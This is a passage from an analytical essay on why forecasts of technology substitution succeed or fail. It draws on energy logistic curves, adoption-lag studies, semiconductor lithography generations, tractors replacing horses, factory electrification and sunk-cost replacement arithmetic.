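| Oil virtually disappears from West Germany by 2000 | Oil supplied nearly two-fifths of reunified Germany's energy in 2000 |

The nuclear figure was close, but it did not come from the logistic trend. Nuclear power's history was too short for Marchetti and Nakicenovic to measure how fast it was spreading, so they chose a cautious rate after looking at official plans for new reactors. A logistic curve would also have kept rising after 2000. The solar projection has been fairly accurate so far for total energy, although solar power is now growing much faster than their hundred-year rule allows.

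The coal forecast was the most serious failure. It was based on the assumption that a declining fuel would keep losing share at a steady rate whatever else happened. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, many power companies went back to coal, and China later built most of its electricity system on it. Coal may still disappear, in which case the forecast would be right about the direction but decades too early. But coal's share of the world's energy has hardly fallen since the forecast was made, so there is no logistic decline from which to calculate a new date.

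The method did so well on the past partly because Marchetti and Nakicenovic already knew what had happened. They had worked out their rules for competition between several fuels from a few historical cases, and the fifty years to 1970 contained no reversal like coal's. They called their projections exploratory, and in a caption in his earlier paper Marchetti warned readers not to treat the charts as predictions. Yet in the same paper he wrote that the slow pace of substitution "rules out" a sizeable contribution from solar power or fusion before 2050.

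### How long technologies take to reach a country

Later studies found average adoption lags close to Comin and Hobijn's 45 years. Comin and Mestieri's *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017) found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, also in 139 countries.

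These adoption lags are estimates, because nobody recorded the first tractor or telephone in most countries. The researchers plot how much each country used a technology over time, adjusted for the size of its economy. The curves have similar shapes, but a curve further to the right indicates that the technology arrived later, and a lower curve indicates less intensive use. Some estimates are very imprecise, and others are implausible, such as those that date a technology's adoption to more than ten years before its invention. Fink and colleagues could use only 57 per cent of their 2,233 combinations of country and technology.

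The average is also a poor forecast for any particular case. In the WIPO estimates, the mean lag was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. A forecaster who knew how early or late each country usually adopts, but nothing about the technology, would typically be off by about 30 years. Knowing the technology's average lag as well would reduce the error to about 19 years, but nobody knows that average when a technology has just appeared.

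All these studies found that newer technologies arrive sooner. Some of the decline in the WIPO figures is probably real, since even technologies invented before 1990 show it. But the recent figures are less convincing, for several reasons:

- Censoring leaves out the slowest countries, which have not adopted yet. No lag for 4G could be longer than 14 years, because the network was invented in 2009 and the data end in 2023.
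- For mobile networks, WIPO counted the people living within reach of a signal, whether or not they had a phone that could use it.
- The starting date can be arbitrary. WIPO dates the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on the roads around 1900. The average lag of 37 years then leads to 2010, which is also the first year for which WIPO had data on electric cars.

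### What an adoption lag leaves out

A country can adopt a technology early and still use it very little. Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but fell further behind in how intensively they used them. On average, countries outside the West used a technology 47 per cent as intensively as Western ones. In Comin and Mestieri's model of economic growth, the two trends together accounted for about three-quarters of the increase in the income gap between Western and non-Western countries from 1820 to 2000. Most of a technology's economic effect therefore seems to come after its first use.

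*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that intensity of use doesn't follow a logistic curve, based on data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. The share of households with electricity has to level off at or below 100 per cent, but the amount of electricity each household uses has no such limit and can keep growing for decades as people buy more appliances. A forecaster who sees the number of adopters levelling off might therefore conclude that a technology has finished spreading when most of the growth in its use is still ahead.

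For forecasts about work, the amount of use matters more than the number of adopters. An office with one computer and an office with a computer on every desk both count as adopters, but they need very different numbers of typists. Similarly, the unusually rapid growth in the number of people using generative AI doesn't measure how much they use it.

An adoption lag contains no information about jobs. The telephone reached the average country in WIPO's data 51 years after its invention. It created jobs for operators, and the machine that replaced them came later, with its own adoption lag. The telephone's adoption date also doesn't show how many messengers or telegraph clerks lost their jobs, or when.

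### Falling costs and open dates

Costs are more predictable than adoption, and Griliches and Mansfield showed that profitability affects how fast a technology spreads, so it would make sense to forecast a technology's cost and estimate its adoption date from that. Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* measures how uncertain such a cost forecast should be.

"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) assumes that a technology's cost changes each year by a steady percentage plus a random shock that later years don't undo. It tests this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from six years of past costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes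 from accumulated shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years, so the squared error is 25 times as large at ten years and the typical error five times as large.

Farmer and Lafond chose those 53 technologies from a set of 66, leaving out 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but someone forecasting in 1960 could not have known that the cost of nuclear power would not clearly fall, so the method would have done worse in actual use.

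They then applied the method to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. In one example, a competing energy source costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and on average gets no cheaper. If solar keeps falling by 10 per cent a year, it catches up after about 11 years, in 2024. But even if the competitor's cost never changes, their formula gives solar about a one-in-six chance of being cheaper in 2019, and the chance doesn't reach five in six until about 2037. A well-tested cost forecast can therefore still leave an 18-year range for when one technology becomes cheaper than another.

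That is only the date when one price falls below another. Buyers may still wait, partly because of the equipment they already own. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production would be harder to forecast than cost, because it was more likely to depart from a steady exponential trend. As a rough illustration, they extended the growth of solar power and projected that it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would generate 16 per cent of the world's electricity in 2050, even with high use of renewables.

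Solar power supplied 7 per cent of electricity in 2024, so the 2027 figure is out of reach, but solar will probably reach the agency's 16 per cent well before 2050. The extrapolation failed even though panel prices kept falling. Farmer and Lafond had pointed out that solar electricity depends not only on panel prices but also on installation, interest rates and sunshine, and that storage costs would matter more as its share grew.

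## Chip-making equipment and sailing ships: missing complements and improving rivals

Cheap solar panels still need storage, and the power sources they compete with may be getting cheaper too. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) argue that missing complements and improving rivals largely determine how long a substitution takes. Most earlier research had focused on the new technology.

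A technology's performance as developed depends on its design and components, but its performance as used also depends on the complements that the user has to combine with it. An electric car's battery is a component because the carmaker builds it in, while a charging station is a complement because the driver has to find one. Buyers compare the old and new technologies as used, so a new product that outperforms its rival as developed can still be worse in use for years.

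Overlooking missing complements can lead forecasters to predict substitution too early. Suppose a new machine needs three complements, and each of the four has an 80 per cent chance of being ready within five years. If those chances are independent, the probability that all four will be ready is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, but a forecaster who considers only the machine would estimate 80 per cent.

### Four combinations

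Adner and Kapoor ask whether the new technology in each contest lacks complements and whether the old one can still improve. The answers give four combinations, and they predict a pace of substitution for each.

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **New technology has its complements** | Fast ("creative destruction"), as when inkjet printers replaced dot-matrix ones | Intermediate, with a long period of coexistence ("robust coexistence"), as with hybrid and petrol engines |
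| **New technology lacks complements** | Very slow, then very fast ("resilience illusion"), as with satellite navigation and paper maps | Slowest ("robust resilience"), as with bar codes and the radio tags meant to replace them |

In the "very slow, then very fast" case, the incumbent keeps most of its market and looks safe only because customers can't yet get the full benefit of its rival. Once the missing complement arrives, the incumbent has no improvements left to offer and customers leave quickly. A forecaster fitting a logistic curve to early sales would have almost no growth to extrapolate until shortly before customers switch.

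### Ten generations of lithography machines

Adner and Kapoor tested these predictions on lithography machines, which chip makers use to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. The machine shines light through a mask, a template of the circuit, onto a light-sensitive coating called the resist. The machine's manufacturer builds in the light source and the lens, but the chip maker has to obtain the mask and the resist separately, which makes them complements.

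Equipment makers launched ten new generations of chip-making machines between 1972 and 2009, each able to print finer details than the dominant generation at the time. Customers were well informed and wanted finer details, since smaller circuits make better and cheaper chips. Resolution, the size of the smallest detail a machine can print, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in machine prices. Customers' ignorance or changing tastes therefore can't explain why some generations became dominant much sooner than others.

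To find out what did, Adner and Kapoor interviewed 32 industry experts and collected sales figures, technical specifications and trade press articles. They measured the pace of substitution as the number of years from a generation's first sale to when its market share passed that of the old generation, counting both the first and last year. The I-line generation, which went on sale in 1985 and took the lead in 1991, therefore counts as seven years.

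They rated a generation as lacking complements if the journal *Solid State Technology* had published more articles than average about problems with that generation's masks and resists. They rated the old generation's room to improve by how much the resolution of its best machines improved after the new generation went on sale. The later generations in the table are named after the wavelength of their light in nanometres (billionths of a metre).

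| New generation | Old generation | Lacked complements? | Did the old one improve a lot? | Years to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Contact | No | No | 2 |
| Projection | Proximity | No | No | 2 |
| G-line | Projection | No | No | 5 |
| 193 immersion | 193 | No | No | 4 |
| I-line | G-line | No | Yes | 7 |
| Electron beam | Projection | Yes | No | Never |
| X-ray | Projection | Yes | No | Never |
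| 248 | I-line | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| 193 | 248 | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| 157 | 193 | Yes | Yes | Never |

The 193 immersion generation of 2005 won quickly because chip makers had to change little to use it. Replacing the air between the lens and the wafer with liquid was difficult for the machine makers. But the wavelength stayed the same, so chip makers could keep using the existing masks and resists with minor improvements.

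The 248 nm generation of machines went on sale in 1988, but existing resists couldn't absorb enough of its light to react properly. Chemists had been presenting papers on the problem since 1984. The number of papers at the industry's annual conference peaked in 1994, and sales took off as that number fell. If the machine's job is to print chips in a factory, it therefore went on sale years before it could do that job.

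X-ray machines, first sold in 1978, never had a suitable mask. The masks had to be the same size as the finished circuit, and the new materials they required weren't rigid enough. G-line machines, which went on sale the same year, used masks five or ten times larger than the circuit. These were much easier to make, and G-line machines overtook the projection generation in five years.

Adner and Kapoor had predicted a very slow start and then a very fast finish for two technologies, X-ray and electron-beam machines, but neither had a fast finish. They reply that the projection generation did collapse quickly, but to a different rival. That fits their view that its position was weak, but a forecaster using their prediction in 1978 would have picked the wrong successor.

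### How old machines kept up

The Rayleigh criterion gives a machine's resolution:

resolution = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

A smaller number is better. The numerical aperture depends mainly on the size of the lens, and k₁ depends largely on the mask and the resist. A new generation of machines usually uses a shorter wavelength, but owners of older machines can get the same benefit from a larger lens or a lower k₁.

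While the 248-nanometre generation still lacked the resist it needed, mask makers developed the phase-shift mask, which lowered k₁ and took the older I-line generation's resolution from 500 to 350 nanometres, a reduction of 30 per cent. This was almost as much as I-line would have gained from switching from 365-nanometre to 248-nanometre light with nothing else changed, which would have reduced the figure by 32 per cent.

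Industry experts repeatedly failed to anticipate such improvements. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) collects their predictions that optical lithography, which uses ordinary or ultraviolet light, was about to reach its limit. The first confident predictions date from 1977. The experts assumed a k₁ of 1.0, a numerical aperture of at most 0.167 and a wavelength of at least 240 nanometres, which gives a limit of 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

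The limit of 0.167 looked like physics, but came partly from what chip makers were used to. A machine also has a depth of focus, which is the margin of error in the distance between lens and wafer:

depth of focus = 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)²

Chip makers wanted this margin to be three times the resolution. If k₁ is 1, that requires

0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)² = 3 × wavelength / numerical aperture

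The wavelength cancels out, leaving a numerical aperture of 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Chip makers then learned to control focus more closely, so they could accept a margin equal to the resolution. Replacing the 3 with a 1 raises the largest usable aperture to 0.5 and makes the resolution three times finer. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon developed lenses that experts had thought impossible to make. Better resists and process control also reduced k₁ to about 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories.

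By 1994 the experts had revised their estimate of the smallest features optical lithography could print to about 0.2 microns. Henderson calculated that, if they were right, a successor would replace optical lithography for the most advanced chips within three or four years. Yet machines using 248-nanometer light reached 0.13 microns in 2001, and a generation of optical machines was still dominant in 2009.

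These errors also made it hard to set a target for the new machines. The designers of the first X-ray machines aimed for a resolution of 1 to 1.5 microns. By 1994, an X-ray machine had to reach about 0.1 microns to be worth buying. IBM alone had spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography.

### The sailing ship effect

Many writers on innovation believe that old technologies improve faster when new ones threaten them, and call this the sailing ship effect. Hudson's *Sailing Ship effect* quotes a paper that traces the idea to S. C. Gilfillan's *Inventing the Ship* of 1935. A popular version, repeated in Rickard's *the sailing ship effect*, is that sailing ships improved more in the fifty years after the steamship's introduction than in the previous three hundred, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

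*The “Sailing-ship Effect” as a Technological Principle* defines the effect more carefully, as improvements that people intentionally seek in an incumbent technology as a rival emerges. Improvements to sailing ships after steamships appeared therefore don't demonstrate the effect on their own, because sailing ships might have improved anyway.

Adner and Kapoor cite the economic historian C. Knick Harley for the claim that sailing ships improved under threat. But Harley's comparison of costs on different routes mainly supports another explanation for the slow change, that steamships took decades to become good enough. A steamship had to carry its own coal, which on a long voyage took up space that could have held cargo. Steam therefore won the short routes first, then longer ones as engines became more efficient. Sail kept some of the longest routes until late in the nineteenth century, and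 didn't need a burst of innovation to do so.

Later researchers disagree about whether there was such a burst. *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition* (Howells, 2002) re-examined two supposedly classic examples of the effect and found it in neither. *The "sailing ship effect"* (Mendonça, 2013) reviewed the maritime history and statistics and could not find it even among sailing ships. *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) did find it among sailing ships, using a new statistical analysis.

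Evidence that sailing ships and steamships influenced each other's development seems to depend on the statistical model. Damásio and Mendonça (2022), in *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time*, compared the average size of British sailing ships and steamships from 1865 to 1914. In a standard linear model, changes in one didn't help predict later changes in the other. In a more flexible model, one type did follow the other. But trying a second model after the first shows no link makes a chance result more likely, and size is only a rough measure of how good a ship is. Shipbuilders could also have made both types larger for shared reasons, such as cheaper metal.

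Lithography offers better evidence about motives because Adner and Kapoor could trace particular decisions. They found three reasons why old machines improved:

- Firms defended them. After Nikon launched the I-line generation, Canon developed larger lenses for G-line machines and moved to I-line only when it could improve them no further.
- Work on the new generation helped the old one. Research into lenses for the 157 generation produced better lenses for 193 machines.
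- The new generation was late. When problems with resists delayed the 193 generation, the industry moved research money back to 248 machines so that chips could keep improving.

Only Canon's decision is a clear sailing ship effect. The third case is the reverse, since the industry improved its old machines because the new ones were failing to arrive. A forecaster should therefore expect an incumbent to keep improving, but has no good reason to assume that a new rival will make it improve faster.

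### Could anyone have made the ratings in advance?

The five generations that had their complements all won within seven years, while the five that lacked them took eleven years or never won. If the "lacked complements" labels had been assigned to five generations at random, there would have been a 1 in 252 chance of their matching the five slowest. Ten cases is a small sample, but chance is not the main concern with this result.

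The evidence that the old technology's improvement also matters is much weaker. Among the generations that had their complements, only I-line faced an old generation that improved a lot, and it took just two years longer than G-line. The measurements are too imprecise to conclude much from that difference. For example, *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, an earlier article by Kapoor and Adner in Semiconductor Digest, says that the projection generation took the lead four years after its launch, while the later study implies one year. Among the generations that lacked complements, the ones facing improving rivals did slightly better, since two of the three eventually won.

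Electron-beam lithography also doesn't fit the scheme well. Pease recounts that researchers were already drawing lines finer than 0.1 microns with electron beams in 1960. But an electron-beam machine could take up to ten hours to finish one wafer, almost ten times as long as an optical machine. Adner and Kapoor count it as superior when it went on sale because they measure performance by resolution. It was far too slow for a factory, and that was a fault in the machine itself, not in its complements.

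These objections matter more because Adner and Kapoor assigned the ratings after the contests had taken place, rather than as predictions. For each generation, they counted articles about missing complements, including some published up to five years after launch, and compared the count with the average for all ten generations, which nobody could have calculated in 1988. But someone could have reached the same yes-or-no answer more simply, because chemists were already working on the resist for 248 machines four years before the first sale.

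Predicting how long the problem would take to solve would have been much harder. Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton that industry roadmaps had forecast mainstream use of new generations within three to five years. More often than not, the new generations took twice as long, and many never succeeded. The industry knew which complements were missing, because its own engineers were writing papers about them, but its forecasts were still too early.

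The rating for the old technology is even more doubtful, because it measures how much the old machines actually improved. If a newcomer takes eleven years to win, its rival has eleven years to improve, so a "high" rating is partly a result of the delay it is supposed to explain. The clearest example is the 248 generation. The industry's 1991 roadmap put its limit at 250 nanometres, to be reached by 1996. That generation eventually reached 130 nanometres, after the industry invested more in it because its successor was late.

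Adner and Kapoor defend the rating on the grounds that their experts agreed unanimously about what had limited each old generation. But those experts had the benefit of hindsight, which the experts in Henderson's history lacked when they underestimated optical lithography for more than fifteen years. Some observers eventually learned from this. Hogan (2002), in *How Low Can You (Optically) Go?*, reported that the old generation still had "a few tricks up its sleeve" three years before the first immersion machines went on sale.

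In a draft from October 2011, Adner and Kapoor also forecast that hydrogen cars would not threaten petrol cars for many years after the fuel cell was ready, because building a hydrogen supply network would take decades. Hydrogen cars are still very rare in 2026, so the forecast has been right so far. Adner and Kapoor did not try to predict when hydrogen cars would succeed. The time needed to build the slowest complement gives an earliest plausible date for substitution, even when nobody can estimate the actual date.

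### Extreme ultraviolet machines

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography is a useful test because it arrived after the period covered by the study's data. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, less than a tenth of that used in the 193-nanometre machines. Resor recalls a roadmap that gave optical lithography about six more years and listed EUV among four possible successors. He says it "didn't last long".

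In their earlier article, written while EUV was still in development, Kapoor and Adner warned that its progress would depend on masks and resists as well as on the machine. They gave no date, but their earlier cases suggested a wait of about a decade after the first sale. The Dutch company ASML shipped its first pre-production EUV machines in about 2010, and chip makers began mass production with them in 2018 and 2019. By about 2020, ASML was earning roughly as much from EUV machines as from immersion machines. If dominance is measured by sales revenue, EUV took about as long to become dominant as the 248 and 193 generations had.

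The warning about a slow start was right, although missing complements were only part of the reason. EUV needed new masks and resists, but one of its longest delays came from a light source too weak to process wafers at a useful speed. The light source is a component of the EUV machine, so the machine itself was not ready for much of that time.

The old generation also kept improving while EUV was late. Chip makers learned to print a single layer of a circuit in several passes through an immersion machine, which let them make finer details than one pass could. They still buy more immersion machines than EUV machines, partly because many layers of a chip don't need the finest details.

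## When it pays to wait: relative costs, sunk equipment and reorganisation

Chip makers that still print their coarser layers on old machines do so because it is cheaper. In many other cases of apparent delay, the new technology may have been better but not yet worth the cost of switching. Forecasters can easily miss this because they compare the full costs of the two technologies, while most of the people deciding whether to switch already own the old one.

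### The replacement rule

Suppose an old machine costs 100 a year to run and 30 in capital costs, meaning interest on its purchase price and depreciation. A new machine that does the same work costs 70 a year to run and 40 in capital costs.

A firm that owns neither machine compares 130 with 110 and buys the new one. A firm that already owns the old machine has spent the money and can't get it back by scrapping the machine. Its 30 a year is a sunk cost, which it bears whatever it decides, so it compares 100 with 110 and keeps what it has. The two rules are

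new buyer switches if: running cost (new) + capital cost (new) < running cost (old) + capital cost (old)

owner switches if: running cost (new) + capital cost (new) < running cost (old)

The same technology can therefore win every new customer and hardly any existing ones. (If the old machine has a resale value, keeping it means giving up that money, which brings the switch forward.)

If the full cost of the new machine starts at 110 and falls by 5 per cent a year, it drops below the old machine's running cost of 100 after about two years, and the owner switches. If the old machine's running cost also falls, by 3 per cent a year, the owner switches when 110 × 0.95ᵗ = 100 × 0.97ᵗ, which takes about four and a half years, more than twice as long.

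Sunk costs can't delay a substitution forever, because old machines wear out and their owners then become new buyers. If machines last 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, a twentieth of them need replacing each year and half within ten years, even if the new machine never gets cheaper. The delay can last a few years for office computers and decades for factory buildings.

### Waiting for a better model

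The owner in this example looked only at current costs. In a 1976 essay, later reprinted as *On technological expectations* (1983), the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers also consider how they expect the technology to change. Behaviour that looks irrational if one assumes no further change often makes sense given those expectations.

The calculation is simple. The capital cost of using a machine for a year is its price now, minus what it will be worth in a year's time, discounted for interest:

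capital cost = price − (value a year later) / (1 + interest rate)

Suppose a new machine's price is 280, interest is 5 per cent, and the machine loses a tenth of its value to wear each year. The capital cost is 280 − 252/1.05, or 40, as in the example. If the buyer expects new machines to be 5 per cent cheaper next year, the expected value of the used machine also falls, from 252 to 239.4. The capital cost rises to 280 − 239.4/1.05, or 52, which raises the new machine's full cost from 110 to 122.

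| Years until the owner switches | Owner expects the new machine's price to hold | Owner expects it to fall 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine's running cost stays the same | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Old machine's running cost falls 3% a year | 4.6 | 9.5 |

The new machine's costs fall by 5 per cent a year in all four cases. The columns differ only in whether the owner expects this fall, and owners who expect it wait twice as long to switch. A new buyer would choose the new machine today in every case, so a forecaster who considered only new buyers could predict the switch nearly ten years too early, even if every owner acted sensibly.

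Renting doesn't avoid the problem, because a firm that rents out machines has to charge for their loss of value. Faster progress can therefore delay adoption, and so can a forecast of it if buyers believe it. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, modelled the decisions of firms that expect improvements, tested the model on data and found support for Rosenberg's argument. But firms that wait also give up the savings the current machine would bring. An expected loss of 12 a year matters when the old and new machines cost nearly the same, but hardly matters when the new one already saves 50.

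### Tractors and horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors caused most of the decline, but they spread slowly at first, and the delay long puzzled economists. Adjusted for inflation, a mid-sized tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers adopted tractors much faster after 1940.

Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* examines how long farmers would have delayed switching from horses to tractors if there had been no obstacles. Each year, the farmers in the model rent the most profitable mix of tractor power, horse power, labour and land, in whatever amounts they like. They never have to borrow, learn or wait for a neighbour to go first. Both tractors and horses need people to work them, but farmers can replace labour with tractors more easily than with horses. The estimates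 imply that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of tractors, farmers use about 1.7 per cent more tractor power per worker, while the equivalent figure for horses is 1.1 per cent.

Manuelli and Seshadri then put the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960 into their model. It closely reproduced the growth in the number of tractors, including its S-shape, even though all the farmers in the model are identical and none of them copies another. It was less accurate for horses, whose numbers fell faster after 1940 in the model than on real farms.

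Two changes account for most of the timing:

- **Wages.** Farm wages, adjusted for inflation, were flat from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need a lot of labour, so they were cheap to keep using until wages rose. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model has about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s.
- **Quality.** The average tractor's quality, estimated from the features that buyers paid for, more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while its price rose only modestly. With quality held at its 1910 level, the model falls far short of the real number of tractors, especially after 1940. Anyone who assumes instead that a tractor of 1910 was as good as one of 1960 will conclude that farmers were slow to buy.

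Farm historians whose work Manuelli and Seshadri cite had reached the opposite conclusion. They usually calculated how large a farm had to be for a tractor to cost less than horses, then counted the farms above that size. Sally Clarke found that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not. She blamed poor access to credit for part of the gap. Byron Lew pointed to uncertainty about crop prices, and Warren Whatley to the way Southern plantations organised their tenants. Even the calculations that included credit or uncertainty implied that farmers had adopted tractors too slowly.

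One weakness of this method is that it takes farm sizes as given. Olmstead and Rhode's *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* found that larger farms bought more tractors and that tractors also made farms larger. A farmer could also hire a neighbour's tractor, so a small farm could use one without owning it.

Olmstead and Rhode found that many farms went through a long stage of using both horses and tractors, largely because most early tractors could pull a plough but could not work between rows of growing crops. A farmer who bought one still needed horses for weeding. Cotton planters had a similar problem with the mechanical picker. Olmstead and Rhode also treated the change as a decision about replacing capital. A farmer who stops buying horses still has working animals for years, so a count of horses lags behind farmers' decisions. On this view, farmers shifted to tractors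 far sooner than most people had thought.

Manuelli and Seshadri's close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. They chose some parameters to match the ratio of tractors to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from what farmers did in between. If farmers had been steadily reluctant to buy tractors, that reluctance would have appeared in the estimates as a feature of farming technology. They also averaged prices over five years, which they acknowledge partly makes up for leaving out adjustment costs. The model takes the tractor's improvement as given, so it leaves out any obstacles that slowed the tractor's designers. It does show that wages and tractor quality *could* explain the timing, so slow adoption doesn't prove that farmers were ignorant or stubborn. But it doesn't refute Clarke's finding that many individual farmers waited too long.

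The model would not have helped a forecaster much either. To get the date right, a forecaster in 1920 would have had to predict how good tractors would become, and also that farm wages would halve in the Depression and double in the decade of the Second World War.

Farm employment fell even later. Hours worked on farms hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, then fell by 76 per cent by 1970. The model reproduces much of the decline up to 1960, which Manuelli and Seshadri take as a sign that machines pushed people off the land. But in their model wages are set outside farming, and farmers mechanise because wages rise. Better pay in the cities could therefore have started the process, and historians of the cotton picker face the same difficulty.

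### From one shaft to many motors

Factory equipment lasted much longer than a horse. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how electricity changed this arrangement in stages.

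American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a short shaft that drove one set of machines. A few gave every machine its own motor, but this "unit drive" did not become the usual method until the 1920s.

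| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of factory capacity for driving machinery | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |

Electricity therefore became dominant shortly before 1919. But these figures don't distinguish a motor that turned an old shaft from one built into a modern machine tool, so they don't show when factories began to use electricity well. Nobody collected statistics on that, so Devine inferred the date for unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the supply of power.

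Contemporaries expected the switch to individual motors to come earlier than it did. In 1904 an engineer named G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive, in which one motor runs several machines, for many purposes. If "soon" meant five years, Dunn was about fifteen years too early.

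Owners had little reason to hurry while they saw electricity only as a cheaper way to turn a shaft. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of production costs, and probably nearer a twentieth, so even halving that cost would have saved only 2 or 3 per cent. Wengenroth (1993) points out in *How They Won the Market Electric Motors in Competition with Steam Engines* that where steam was already in place, electricity could hardly compete on energy costs. It therefore had to offer something that steam couldn't easily do.

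The large gains came from rearranging the factory. Without shafts, a manufacturer could place machines in the order of the work instead of in rows beneath the shafts. Overhead cranes could move materials through the space where the belts had been, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor of engineering, summarised reports from manufacturers that output had often risen by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

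Most of these gains required redesigning the plant, and few owners were willing to write off equipment that still worked. In the earlier example, suppose reorganising an existing plant costs the equivalent of 20 a year and never gets cheaper. The owner then waits about six years instead of two, even without expecting prices to fall. Someone building a new factory avoids this cost by laying it out for the new machines from the start.

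Besides sunk equipment, a lack of suitable machines and cheap power held back unit drive. In 1901 toolmakers did not generally build machines to connect directly to a motor. Cheap power from electric utilities came even later. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought it for 57 per cent. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, nevertheless attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to old plants that still worked too well to be worth replacing.

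Japan's experience is a partial test of this explanation. By 1930 its factories had electrified further than American ones, and many of its small weaving mills went straight from hand looms to electric power looms, so they had no steam engines to scrap. But Japanese firms also adopted a technology that others had already perfected, which would have sped up adoption in any case.

Forecasters can make some use of this pattern, because new installations change before the total stock does. The General Electric engineer who defended group drive in 1926 also thought unit drive already predominated in newly installed equipment. Someone who tracked only new factories, or only farmers' purchases of horses, would have seen the substitution years before it appeared in the totals.

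### Dynamos and computers

Electrification raised productivity late and then very fast. For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to inputs of labour and capital) grew by less than 1 per cent a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

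Electricity was only part of that cause. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the postwar laws, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour just when electricity gave them better ways to do it. British manufacturers faced a similar rise in wages and also electrified quickly between the wars, but their productivity growth rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 per cent a year. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience with expensive labour, and that American high schools supplied workers who were easier to train.

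In 1990, when economists were wondering why computers were spreading everywhere without raising productivity growth, the economic historian Paul David compared computers to factory electrification in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He argued that electrification had no effect on manufacturing productivity growth until the early 1920s. By then, four decades had passed since the first central power station opened, and slightly more than half of factory drive capacity was electric. He expected computers to take a similarly long time.

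Triplett (1998) objected that computing and electricity had very different price histories. The price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years, while the price of electricity only began to fall in its fourth decade. Under the replacement rule, a mill beside a river had no reason to electrify, because converting water power into electricity and back again cost more than using it directly. Electricity therefore spread first to new uses and new places, and displaced the old methods much later. Computing became so cheap that mechanical calculators were soon not worth keeping, even for people who had already paid for them, so computers displaced old methods before they spread to new uses. Triplett argued that by 1998 firms had already computerised their most valuable tasks, and that later applications would be worth less. He also suggested that businesses might have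 bought too many computers.

David and Wright replied that David's own comparison of the two price declines refuted this objection. They thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge in productivity was inevitable or when one would come.

American productivity growth sped up in about 1995, a little over four decades after the first commercial computers, and slowed again about ten years later. The interval is close to the one for electricity, but two cases can agree by chance, and part of the surge came from the industries that made computers rather than from offices that had reorganised around them. David and Wright also describe firms that added personal computers to their existing mainframes and used them as little more than terminals, much as factory owners had added motors to existing shafts.

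### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics that people use to judge whether a technology is working. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe this problem in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). When a firm buys a computer, statisticians record an investment, but when it spends money on retraining staff, redesigning procedures and finding out what the computer is good for, they mostly record a cost, even though the results will be useful for years.

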